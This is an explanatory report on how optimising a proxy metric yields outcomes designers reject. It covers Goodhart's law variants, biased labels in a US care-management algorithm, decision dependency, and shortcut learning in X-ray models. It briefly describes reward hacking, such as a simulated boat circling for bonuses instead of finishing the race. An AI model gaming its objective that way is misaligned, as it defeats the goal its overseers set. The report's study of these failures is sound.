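# When optimising a metric produces outcomes its designer would not choose, and what a data scientist can do about it

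## From what a practitioner wants to what a model is trained on

In machine learning, a developer picks a quantity that a computer can calculate, instead of writing out rules, and a training procedure adjusts a model to make that quantity as high or as low as it can. The quantity might be the share of photographs the model labels correctly, or the minutes people spend watching a video. It is rarely everything the developer cares about, so a model can do exactly what its training selected for and still produce results the developer would reject. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, describes optimising metrics as the core of most current AI approaches and warns of grave harms when people do it unthinkingly. This report examines when optimising a metric produces unwanted results, how general the problem is, and what a working data scientist can do about it.

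In an invented example, the head of support at a software company wants customers' problems solved. Nobody records whether a problem is solved, but the ticketing software records when a ticket closes, so the data team trains a system to maximise the number of tickets closed within a day. For each new ticket, the system picks one of three replies: a troubleshooting guide, a handover to an engineer, or a warning that the ticket will close in twelve hours unless the customer objects. After a month, the share of tickets closed within a day has risen from 60% to 90%. The head of support then reads some of those tickets and finds that most customers with hard problems got the warning and gave up.

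The *goal* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, the goal is solved problems. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that takes the goal's place, such as tickets closed within a day. In formulas, G is the goal and M is the proxy. The *objective* is narrower still, the exact quantity that training raises or lowers, and several people's choices separate it from the goal.

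### The chain from value to decision

The company's owners begin with a value, such as treating customers well. The head of support turns that value into a concept she can manage, the solved problem. This concept already leaves out both courtesy and fixing the product so that the next customer doesn't need to write in.

The data scientist then needs a *target variable*, or label, which is the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Here it is 1 if the ticket closed within 24 hours and 0 if it did not. Whoever designed the ticketing software years ago, probably for billing or staffing, influenced this label as much as the data scientist did. A ticket that the customer abandoned counts as 1, while a difficult fault that an engineer fixed properly in thirty hours counts as 0. Both are problems of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant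 to capture.

Data scientists tend to be less strict about construct validity than about accuracy. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they put together target variables from whatever data they already had. Many tolerated flaws in validity if the target was simpler or cheaper, but several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One used an AU-ROC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. AU-ROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own contacts cannot establish how common this habit is, but Guerdan and colleagues offer a general explanation for it, which is that accuracy reduces to a single number while a case for validity needs several kinds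 of evidence.

A real chain can be longer than the invented one. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, report six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, during which one of them worked on the team. A subsidiary of the company sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying. Business staff defined a good lead as one the dealer could finance. But few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the teams turned to credit scores. They had scores for only about a tenth of the leads, and these were ranges because US law barred the company from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. According to market research and word of mouth, a score over 500 made approval much more likely, so the teams ended up defining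 "quality" as a score above 500.

For people close to that line, the models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later explained the failure by saying how hard it is to tell one low credit score from another. He did not mention the original aim, which was leads that dealers would value.

For the support desk, the next choice is the *loss function*, the formula that turns each prediction into a penalty. The data scientist usually makes this choice, often by accepting a software library's default. A common loss function is the log loss. If the model gave probability *p* to a ticket closing in time, the penalty is −ln *p* if it did and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. A prediction of 0.9 therefore gets a penalty of about 0.11 when it comes true and 2.30 when it does not. The objective is the average penalty over all the old tickets. Unless somebody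 adds weights, a wrong prediction about a hospital locked out of its records counts the same as an equally wrong one about the colour of a logo.

The rest of training is mechanical. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, perhaps a few dozen or perhaps billions, which start at more or less arbitrary values. The training procedure runs the formula on some old tickets, computes the loss, works out whether raising or lowering each number slightly would reduce it, adjusts the numbers accordingly, and repeats. The calculation doesn't take into account why a change reduces the loss. If tickets containing the word "thanks" tend to close quickly, the numbers shift to fit that pattern, whether the customers who wrote it were satisfied or politely giving up. The data scientist chooses the records and the inputs, and the model can't learn anything that is in neither.

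So far the model only predicts. The maximising happens at the last link, when a product manager or engineer decides how to use the predictions. Here the rule is to send the reply with the highest predicted chance of closing the ticket in a day. For a forgotten password, that might be the guide, at 0.95. For a corrupted database, the guide might score 0.40, the engineer (who needs two days) 0.30, and the warning message 0.85. In the old records, engineers mostly sent that message to customers who had stopped writing because their problem had gone away, but the new rule sends it to people who still have the problem. Their tickets close anyway, as predicted, even though the engineers' reason for sending the message no longer applies.

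### Bugs, errors, unwanted patterns and self-defeating scores

Four quite different troubles can look alike on the support desk's dashboard, and people often call all of them "the model getting it wrong".

A bug is a fault in the implementation that stops the code from computing what its author meant. For example, software might log ticket arrivals in one time zone and closures in another, making some slow tickets look fast. Correcting the code fixes the problem.

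An ordinary prediction error is a wrong prediction by a model that works as intended, such as a 0.9 probability of quick resolution for a ticket that stayed open for a week. Every model of an uncertain world makes such errors, and more data or better inputs usually reduce them.

A model can also learn an accurate pattern that the designer does not want it to use. Suppose customers who write in halting English give up sooner, so their tickets close faster. The pattern is real and holds in new data, so collecting more tickets would only confirm it. The company still does not want to send those customers the warning message more readily than others.

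The 90% closure rate is the high score that defeats the goal. The code works correctly and the predictions are good. TDWI (2026), a trade publisher for data professionals, describes a simulated racing boat that circled to collect bonuses and never finished the course, and says such cases are not failures of implementation. When a system that learns from rewards gets a high score in a way that defeats the goal, researchers call it reward hacking.

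The distinction matters in practice because the usual check in machine learning, scoring the model on records held back from training, catches only some of these problems. It exposes ordinary prediction errors and some bugs. It does not expose an unwanted pattern that really predicts the label, or a label that misses the goal, since the held-back tickets carry the same label. Passi and Barocas describe the problem with policing data, where developers use arrests to stand for crime. If the training and test records are wrong in the same way, the score measures how well the model predicts arrests and does not show when the model is wrong about crime.

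### What it means that a designer "would not choose" an outcome

Whether the designer would reject an outcome, after seeing both the result and how it came about, is a better test than whether the outcome was surprising. A surprise can be welcome. The support system might learn to ask one well-placed question about the software version that solves a third of all tickets, even though nobody planned it. The designer also needs to see how the result came about, because a good result can be achieved in an unacceptable way. For example, average solving time might fall because the system puts customers who write in halting English at the back of the queue.

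This test assumes a designer with a settled view, and there may not be one. The finance director, who pays the engineers, may be content with the 90% figure. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of a committee whose members have incompatible goals. There may be no coherent metric that achieves all of them, and a compromise that doesn't resolve the conflict can create incentives that make no sense to anyone. Whether the support system has failed then depends on whose goal counts, which a data scientist can't determine from ticket data.

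People also find out what they value by looking at results. The head of a data science team at a large education company told Guerdan and colleagues about an automatic essay scorer that gave marks from one to six. The team used the most prominent accuracy measure in the field, quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the model's marks with human ones and penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap. The more accurate model never awarded a six. Some students would not accept less than a six and made thirty, forty or even sixty attempts at an essay.

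This behaviour is unsurprising when penalties are squared. Suppose an essay has a 50% chance of deserving a six, 30% a five and 20% a four. A mark of six has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1. A mark of five has a lower expected penalty, 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, even though six is the most likely to be correct. A designer can easily leave out the requirement that students be able to reach the top of the scale, which becomes obvious once someone has seen a scale whose top mark is never awarded.

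### Goodhart's law

The best-known name for this family of problems, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, Goodhart (2007) also says he was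 credited with undermining monetarism "without much justification".

The social scientist Donald Campbell arguably had the same idea first, observing that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort what it is meant to monitor. Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", about organisations that reward one kind of behaviour and want another. Kerr's title describes the support desk well. But Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward which looks foolish against one of them may be sensible given both. A support desk with a growing queue has some reason to reward speed while hoping for care, though someone should make that choice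 deliberately.

The wording that most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since he says only that a regularity *tends* to collapse. Neither implies that performance on the goal itself gets worse. Closures could stop being a reliable guide to how many problems the desk solves, even if it solves more than before. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent attempts to distinguish mathematically between cases where optimising a proxy helps the goal and cases where it does harm.

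"Goodhart's law" also covers several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| Variant | Mechanism | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy equals the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for high M also selects for noise. | The manager adopts the best of fifty reply templates by closure rate. Part of its lead was an easy week, and it solves fewer problems than the rate suggests. |
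| Extremal | Selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. | Among engineers who closed 40% to 70% of tickets in a day, the faster ones also solved more. A desk can reach 99% only by closing unsolved tickets. |
| Causal | The person in charge intervenes and breaks the link between proxy and goal. | Engineers used to close tickets because they had solved them. The manager sets every ticket to close itself at hour 23, and closing no longer carries any information about solving. |
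| Adversarial | Someone with different aims responds to the proxy. | Staff who earn a bonus per closure split one complaint into three easy tickets. |

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. Goodhart's own account supports the second objection, because he explains the collapse by behaviour and not by random noise. People adjust what they do to meet a target, and authorities that have announced one may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. A list that includes the regressional variant is still more useful to a data scientist, because noise will inflate the winning template's closure rate even at a desk where everyone is honest.

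*Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a predictor whose training data are clean but whose future subjects can alter their own inputs at a known cost. Customers who learn that the word "urgent" brings an engineer would be such subjects. The distortion depends on the cost of altering the inputs and on how the statistician fitted the model. In some versions of the problem, the statistician can predict how people will alter their inputs and adjust the model's coefficients to allow for it.

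## Choosing what the model predicts

A model can predict its label accurately for every group of people and still select the wrong people if the label is a poor stand-in for the goal. The best-documented case comes from American health care. Many hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need it most. As of 2019, such software scored about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

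In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools. They had the model's inputs, its scores, its label and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. The software prompted a doctor to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

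The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. This was a reasonable choice because sicker people usually need more care, insurers already record what care costs, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. Cost was also the industry's usual measure, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it.

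When the algorithm gave Black and White patients the same score, their later costs were almost the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

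Both findings can be true because the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty still made care harder to reach, through transport, work and childcare, and that distrust and discrimination also played a part. More data would not have helped, because even a model that predicted cost perfectly would tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

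### What a different label changed

To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that swapped a White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity, but it does not show what a better label would achieve, because the simulation made its swaps using health records from the year the model was trying to predict.

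They trained three new models that differed only in the label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. For each model, the table shows what share of each outcome the 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
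|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the other two. Predictive performance alone would have given a data scientist little reason to worry about the choice of label, yet that choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

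The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the company kept the inputs and the training process but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This figure may make the new label look slightly better than it is, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. The count is therefore also a proxy for health, and it probably misses more illness among people who see doctors less.

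### Care-management tools since 2019

According to Government Technology, a trade publication, New York's health and financial regulators responded quickly to the study, writing to UnitedHealth Group in October 2019 about its product Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied, correctly, that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", which nobody had disputed.

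Since then, some developers have chosen to predict something other than cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model at the University of California, Davis, that predicts whether a patient will go to hospital or an emergency department in the next twelve months. The team compared predicted with actual visits by race, gender and neighbourhood. Such visits are a closer measure of illness than cost is, but they also depend on access to care. People who can't get an ordinary appointment may end up in the emergency department.

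*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) notes that these algorithms are still often designed to predict spending. A Norwegian project, *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* (2026), also targets high cost and suggests using the models to guide prevention. Cost may be the goal for a public health service planning its budget, but it is a weaker guide to whom a programme can help. *Charlson comorbidity health analytics* (2026) concludes that selecting patients by high past costs or frequent admissions has mostly not led to successful interventions, and notes that both usually fall the following year anyway. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, because some of the most expensive patients were having an unusually bad year.

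Checking models for bias has become more common, but it is still less common than checking them for accuracy. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that, among hospitals using machine learning, the share that tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024, while the share that did so for accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.7%. Comparing labels need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for spotting a biased label early and tries it on the three labels above, using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records.

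US law now covers these tools too, with some duties that depend on their inputs. A federal rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age or similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The algorithm in the 2019 study left out race but used age and sex, so these duties would probably apply to it. A cost model with no demographic inputs would fall only under the general ban, even if its label caused the same harm. A court has since struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but the US health department, HHS, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections on race, age and disability.

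### When past decisions change the recorded outcome

Even a label that measures the right thing can mislead if somebody has already acted on the problem. A patient who got extra nursing and stayed out of hospital looks low-risk in the records. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this *decision dependency*, meaning that past decisions affect the outcomes a model learns from.

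In their notation, X is a person's recorded features, T is 1 if the person received the intervention and 0 if not, and Y is the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the person would have had without the intervention. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for people with features X, given the decisions staff made. Someone deciding whom to help usually needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome those people would have without the intervention.

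In an invented example, a hospital has records on 1,000 patients with heart failure and 1,000 with diabetes. Its nurses enrolled most of the heart failure patients in a support programme, but few of the diabetic patients.

| | Heart failure | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the programme | 800 | 100 |
| Of these, later admitted as emergencies | 80 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Patients not on the programme | 200 | 900 |
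| Of these, later admitted as emergencies | 80 (40%) | 180 (20%) |
| All patients later admitted | 160 (16%) | 190 (19%) |

A model trained on all the records learns the rates in the bottom row and ranks diabetes as the greater risk. If the hospital follows this ranking, it will move places on the programme from heart patients to diabetic ones. But heart patients have twice the risk without the programme, 40% against 20%, and look safe in the records because the programme worked.

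One fix is to train only on the untreated cases, which gives 40% and 20% directly:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The other is to reweight the patients. Each untreated patient gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a patient with the same features goes untreated, and each treated patient gets a weight of zero. Only 20% of heart patients went untreated, so each of them counts five times. Their 80 admissions become 400 out of 1,000, again 40%. Each untreated diabetic patient counts 1.11 times, so 180 admissions become 200, or 20%. A third option is to train the model on everyone, with T as an input, and set T to 0 when making predictions.

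All of these rest on assumptions that the data can't fully confirm:

- *Conditional ignorability*: among people with the same recorded features, who got the intervention has nothing to do with how they would have fared without it. Suppose the nurses chose the frailest heart patients by looking at them, and 60% of those 800 would have gone to hospital without help. The true risk for the whole group is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, and both fixes still give 40%.
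- *Overlap*: every kind of patient needs some chance of having gone untreated. If the nurses had enrolled all 1,000 heart patients, there would be nobody to learn from.
- *Consistency and no interference*: an untreated patient's recorded outcome must be the one that patient would have without the programme, and must not depend on who else is on it. This fails if the programme takes up clinic appointments that other patients would have used.

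Even a correct estimate of E[Y(0) | X] doesn't identify the patients who would benefit most. In the example, the programme cuts admissions by 30 percentage points for heart patients and by 10 for diabetic patients, so the higher-risk group also happens to benefit more. A third group might have a 70% risk that the programme barely changes. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the neediest patients gain the most, because estimating each person's benefit is a much harder causal problem.

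### How data scientists and language models pick targets

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, who weighed a target's validity against four other criteria: how well a model could predict it, how simple it was to explain and maintain, how much it would cost to obtain, and whether the same definition would work at another school or hospital.

When a target fell short, some data scientists borrowed one from an earlier project, and others combined several outcomes into one. One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. The new target was easier to predict, partly because it was closely related to blood markers already among the inputs. The switch was tolerable in a project meant to demonstrate a method, but the new target would have been a poor basis for treating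 patients.

Other adjustments made the target more valid. A data scientist at a maths tutoring company wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers, but had reading scores from only a few schools. The team used pupils' behaviour in an early lesson as a stand-in for reading ability and checked it against the scores they had. Another data scientist worked with a vet to define which animals in clinical notes counted as having a given disease, and they revised the definition 20 to 30 times by looking at cases it got wrong. The makers of the care-management algorithm could have run a similar check by comparing costs with health records at one hospital before selling the tool to many.

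Only one of the fifteen described dropping a project over a flaw of this kind. The model predicted coeliac disease with good accuracy, but the training data covered only patients whom doctors had tested, and doctors test people who already look ill. The hospital wanted to use the model on everyone who came to the clinic, and its accuracy on tested patients could not show how well it would work on the rest.

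Data scientists now hand some of this work to language models, and there is evidence that analysts often accept an AI agent's choice of outcome. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on three tasks with decision dependency: screening calls about child welfare, choosing patients for care management, and choosing jobseekers for training. They described the task and data to each model and asked for Python code, varying how much guidance the prompt gave, and collected 9,240 responses. One of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.8, graded all the responses, including its own, and one of the researchers checked a sample of the grades by hand. The table shows how often the code used a suitable method for estimating the outcome without intervention, first for six older models and then for five newer ones.

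| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 23% | 0% / 2% | 20% / 78% |
| Plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff will use the predictions | 51% / 100% | 57% / 99% | 51% / 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and procedure | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% |

Without guidance, 3 of 330 health care responses handled the problem. The models did better on the employment data, which come from a study that economists have used for decades to teach causal inference. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better because their training data included literature on that study.

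In 57% of the newer models' unguided child-welfare responses, the explanation included the fact that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not account for it. Most of those responses included a warning that the predictions did not describe risk without intervention, so a careful reader could have caught the mismatch. Assumptions were easier to miss. When the prompt specified training on untreated cases only, 21% of the newer models' responses named any assumption that the method needs, compared with 2.4% of the older models' responses.

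The researchers graded the method but never ran the code, so their results don't show how far off the predictions would be. In the health care data, only about 0.9% of records involved the programme, and leaving those records in would change little for most patients. The task also set cost as the outcome to predict, so a response could get full marks for handling decision dependency and still repeat the mistake from 2019.

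The easiest lesson for a practitioner to apply is to write down, before asking for code, who might already have acted on the people in the data and which outcome the decision depends on. With the newer models, a few plain sentences were nearly always enough.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Some labels reflect past prejudice. St George's Medical School withdrew an admissions algorithm that screened out women and ethnic minorities because it had learned from earlier admissions decisions, and Amazon's recruiting model penalised applications from women's colleges. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a statistical test for this kind of failure. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not capture what it shouldn't.

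The test applies to a finished model that gives each person a score. The analyst names one or more permissible outcomes, which are imperfect but acceptable proxies for the goal, and an impermissible outcome, such as gender. All must be yes-or-no variables. The test has three steps.

1. **Calibrate.** Using data held back from training, the analyst fits a separate curve for each outcome that converts the model's score into a probability. A score meant to predict grades also becomes a prediction of gender, as good as this kind of curve can extract from it.
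2. **Compare losses.** On fresh data, the analyst computes each person's penalty for each prediction, for instance with the log loss. With one permissible outcome, a standard test on the paired differences shows whether its penalties tend to be lower than those for the impermissible outcome. With several, the analyst ranks the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted, averages the rank of the impermissible one, and checks how often random shuffling produces an average as high.
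3. **Read the result.** The test starts from the assumption that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible ones. If the data contradict this strongly enough, the model passes. If they don't, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

Coston's main example uses records of US law students. A simple model uses a student's admissions test score and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three, gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%, so the model passed the test for gender. Race, recorded only as white or non-white, was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students, so the model failed the test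 for race. A version that Coston trained specifically to hide race also failed.

The race result needs some care because 93% of the students in the data are white, and calibration doesn't remove the effect of such lopsided groups. If the score were pure noise, calibration would give every student a 0.93 probability of being white, with a log loss of only 0.07 for the 93% who are. It would also give every student a 0.5 probability of having above-median grades, with a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore look better predicted than grades for 93% of students, even though the score contained no information about either.

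This objection does not remove the worry about the original model, because its AU-ROC, which does not depend on group sizes, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The failure of the version trained to hide race is harder to interpret, because its correlation with race was 0.10, down from 0.39, and lower than its correlation with first-year grades. An analyst using the test on groups of different sizes could also report how much the score reduces each loss compared with giving everyone the average probability.

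A model can also pass the test and still be flawed. The test takes the permissible outcomes as given, and they can be poor. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions looked for benefit fraud using a label that counted any inaccurate claim, including honest mistakes. A model could predict that label far better than it predicts age or disability and still be bad at finding fraud. The test also isn't designed to detect the fault in the care-management algorithm, which caused harm because the same score meant different things for Black and White patients. The average score was at the 50th percentile for White patients and the 52nd for Black patients, so the score held little information about race.

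If a model doesn't pass, Coston recommends collecting more evaluation data first. If that doesn't settle the question, the next step is to reconsider the choice of target and whether the task suits prediction at all. Adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of testing, since enough repeated tests will eventually produce a pass by luck.

### Not building the predictor

When no available target is good enough, the team can decline to build the model, as the coeliac team did. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang and colleagues make a general case for refusing more often. They examine systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them and, according to Zhang and Coston's summary, find recurring harms and limitations. They conclude that developers are responsible for justifying these systems.

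*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that accurate prediction alone often achieves little. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had weak or no effects on students' success. In a trial of software that recommended programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. But a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, whose protocol included people who acted on the data, found that advising students with the help of data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also note that ranking people for scarce help can distract from providing more of it. For example, a hospital with enough nurses for every patient who needs one has much less use for a risk score.

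Without a model, somebody would still have to make the decision, and people use proxies too. Liu and colleagues discuss this "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning what an organisation would do without the model. For housing vouchers, the alternative is a set of priority categories that mix local ties, health needs and old ideas about who deserves help. Nobody designed those categories to predict a particular housing outcome, and they may be harder to audit than a model. In a 2019 news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the data scientist Rayid Ghani said his team had compared algorithms with human decisions in health, criminal justice and education, and found that the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. His team had not published the analyses, so this is weak evidence.

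Doctors at the hospital in the 2019 study had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the algorithm's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. The doctors could see the algorithm's scores, so these figures don't show whom they would have chosen on their own.

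Wang and colleagues' demand for justification is compatible with this reply. A developer can meet that demand by comparing the model with whatever would replace it, using the best available measure of the goal. For a care-management programme, the comparison should include a rule that needs no machine learning, such as offering places to the patients with the most chronic conditions on record.

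## Patterns that improve the score but that the practitioner rejects

Even when the label is well chosen, a model can learn to predict it from a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but that the designer would not want the model to use. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists some shortcuts that researchers have found, including image backgrounds, rare words and habits of clinical practice. The right fix depends on why the pattern predicts the label. The pattern may be a coincidence in the sample, a real regularity that is dangerous to act on, or a result of past decisions that the organisation does not want to repeat.

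### Accidents of the sample

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AU-ROC of 0.931 on held-back images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

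Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospital systems apart. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's held-back images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data, and the NIH about 80% of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore puts most pairs in the right order, and this scored 0.861 without using the X-rays.

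A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place on the patient to label left and right. Cropping it out would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

To find out how much this mattered, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each institution varied.

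| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AU-ROC on new images from both | AU-ROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every uneven split raised the score at the familiar hospitals and lowered it in Indiana, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. A model that uses a shortcut can still do better than the alternatives. In the full data, the network trained on both systems scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 for a network trained on Mount Sinai alone and 0.725 for one trained on the NIH alone. But its score of 0.931 at the familiar hospitals greatly overstated how well it would do anywhere new.

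Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, counts this result as reward hacking, although nobody trained the network with rewards. Similar accidents affected early work on COVID-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most of the published studies it discusses took their non-COVID images from a collection of chest X-rays of children aged one to five. A network could distinguish these images from those of adult COVID patients by recognising a child's chest.

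Because the pattern is an accident of data collection, collecting the data differently can remove it. In the experiment above, balancing the pneumonia rate across hospitals removed it, and testing at a hospital that supplied no training data exposes any similar patterns that remain. These patterns can also occur within one hospital, so using data from only one is not a safe alternative. A network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one set of images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

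Testing a model at other sites also misses any shortcut that works at all of them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which shows up on an X-ray. A network that learned to look for tubes might pass tests at hospitals around the world but miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived at the emergency department and not yet been given a tube.

### Real patterns that are dangerous to act on

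In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) recounts that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. This is another example of decision dependency, since a hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would remove the care that had lowered their death rate.

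More data would confirm the pattern, and so would a test at any hospital that treats asthmatics the same way. Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

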